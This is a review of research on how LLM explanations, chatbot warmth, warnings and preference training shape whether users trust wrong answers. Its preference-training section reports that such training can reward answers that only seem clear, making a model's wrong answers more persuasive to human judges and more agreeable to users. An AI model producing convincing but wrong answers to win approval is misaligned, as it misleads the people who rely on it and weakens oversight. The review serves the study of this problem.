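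In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose a task that people could rarely check for themselves. They gave five groups of 25 high school graduates difficult math, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged whether each of eight answers was correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Half of the answers were wrong.

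Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the full text of the model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. In the table, "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
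| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but by their own definition, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers slightly (58.0% against 54.2%) and acceptance of right answers much more. The full reasoning did not change acceptance of wrong answers. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of four to seven points could easily be due to chance.

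People said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, although only half of all the answers in the study were right. They judged the answers correctly 55.8% of the time in these cases, compared with 66.7% when they found the reasoning unhelpful. Some of that difference may reflect the problems themselves, since muddled reasoning may be a sign of a wrong answer.

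### Warm and neutral chatbots

A friendly tone can make an answer pleasant to read without changing its content. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) randomly assigned 199 people to a warm or a neutral chatbot. They created the warm answers by having a model rewrite the neutral ones with emotional words and emojis. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with an offer to explore the topic further.

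Participants answered six multiple-choice questions on subjects such as forests and internet rights. The researchers chose questions that tend to confuse chatbots, and each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could also search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

People agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm (p = 0.030). After adjustment for factors such as trust in chatbots, the odds of agreeing were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. Both results are possible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

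The evidence for an effect of warmth is fairly weak. The effect was significant for wrong answers but not for right answers or for all answers together, although the estimates were in the same direction. Participants rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.78 out of 7 compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so a bigger contrast in tone might have had a bigger effect.

Trust made a clearer difference. People who generally trusted chatbots did better when the chatbot was right, did worse when it was wrong, and were less likely to check other sources. Checking was mostly a matter of habit, since 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. A search button beside the answer therefore does little to protect people who don't check.

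### Warnings

Chatbots commonly display a warning like "AI can make mistakes." In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed warnings work better for people seeking health information. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the standard warning. The other four read a series of cards, each describing a risk, giving an example of a poor health reply and explaining what was wrong with it. Some cards covered general risks of AI, and others covered risks specific to health. Some groups also read about how language models work, including that they generate text by probability.

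Everyone then viewed the same five conversations with a chatbot, on subjects from diabetes to loneliness, and answered questions about AI.

| Average rating out of 5 | Standard line | Detailed warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence about when to rely on AI | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The fall in trust was statistically significant, and health-specific warnings lowered trust further than general ones. Explaining how models work had no clear additional effect. The small difference in confidence about when to rely on AI could easily be due to chance.

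Zhou and colleagues had predicted that warnings would make people more confident about when to use AI. Participants' comments suggest one reason the warnings didn't. Many said they should verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. One wrote, "I did not know how convincingly it could be presented as facts." That person had learned that chatbots can be convincing when they are wrong, but still had no way to identify such mistakes.

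Average confidence did not change, but exploratory analyses found differences between people. Only those who did well on a two-question test of AI knowledge became more confident about when to rely on AI. People who least enjoy analytical thinking became less confident. Without detailed warnings, those who knew least about AI trusted it most and were surest about when to use it, so a drop in their confidence might be an improvement.

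The study doesn't show whether lower trust helped people overall, because it measured confidence with a single question and never tested whether people relied on AI at the right times. Lower trust helps people who trust bad answers but harms people who reject good ones. The effect of detailed warnings also depended on the task. They made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but people still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship.

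Earlier research on warnings about scientific misinformation also found mixed effects. Salzmann and colleagues describe an experiment with labels stating that fact-checkers disputed a text. The labels made people more skeptical and more willing to consult an expert, but easy texts remained more persuasive than difficult ones.

### How preference training can reward answers that seem clear

Developers may unintentionally teach models to write in ways that raise users' confidence too far. A common form of preference training works in four steps:

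1. The model writes two or more answers to the same question.
2. People choose the answer they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices.
4. They adjust the first model so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly.

Training on people's choices between answers rewards correctness only if correctness affects those choices. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers, each with a correct but awkward answer and a wrong but clear one. They spot the mistake in 30 pairs and choose the correct answer. In the other 70, they go by clarity and pick the wrong answer 56 times, which is a majority of all 100 comparisons. Training on these choices would favor the wrong answers, even though nobody wanted a wrong answer.

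Real pairs of answers are rarely so lopsided. Clear answers are often correct too, and training can then improve both clarity and correctness. The danger is greatest when the question is too hard for the people choosing between answers, or when they have too little time to check.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preference training could explain why the models' explanations sounded surer than the models' own probabilities warranted, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. They also suggest that once a model has written an answer, the most likely text to follow may be an argument for that answer. Their experiments did not test either idea.

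In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement from preference training came from longer answers, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of that improvement. In 2024, Xuanchang Zhang and colleagues found that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favored formats such as lists, bold text and emojis. Preference training can therefore make answers long and neatly formatted rather than short and simple.

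In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. They asked people to judge answers the model wrote before and after the training, with only a few minutes for each. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long passage and 18 points on programming tasks.

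Wen's results come from older models and from people working under time pressure, so they show what can happen, not how often it happens in current chatbots. Later research also links the problem to tone. Palod and colleagues cite work in which training models to be warmer and more satisfying made them less accurate and more likely to agree with users. Yazan's experiment kept the facts the same in both versions, so it would not have detected a loss of accuracy from such training.

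### Explanations and sources that helped

Length, warmth and a confident tone can be as common in wrong answers as in right ones, so they don't help users tell the two apart. It would be more useful to show users something that tends to differ between right and wrong answers. The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that the model's own confidence is one example. Marusich and colleagues also cite their own earlier experiment, in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI prediction with its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone.

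Another possibility is to show arguments for and against an answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, only this format clearly helped people both accept more right answers (67.7% against 60.4%) and accept fewer wrong ones (46.9% against 54.2%) than those who saw only the answer. Their judgments were correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for the answer-only group. People who saw the full reasoning did equally well overall, but only because they accepted more right answers. These differences are also small enough to be due to chance, so the for-and-against format needs a larger trial.

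Showing both sides did not work best for everyone. Among people who said they already knew how to solve a problem, those who saw only the answer were right 80.0% of the time and those who saw both sides 61.5%. These groups were small, but someone who knows the subject may gain little from an argument against a correct answer. Showing both sides seemed to help most when people thought they might solve the problem with more time. Their judgments were then correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 47.4% when they saw only the answer.

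Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers, presumably because they gave people a visible reason for doubt. Editing that hides a contradiction without resolving it could therefore make an answer easier to read but its error harder to notice.

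People may benefit from a second opinion even if it comes from another AI. In Yazan's study, participants who consulted more AI sources got more questions right, while those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites did not. Participants chose whether to check sources, so this may partly reflect differences between those who checked and those who didn't. A second AI tool is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

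Explanations can also save time. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people checked factual claims with either ChatGPT's explanations or Wikipedia passages. Both groups were about equally accurate and the ChatGPT group was faster, but its accuracy fell when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. Yazan and colleagues also cite a study on medical questions in which people could search the web as well as consult an AI. Searching reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, though people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.
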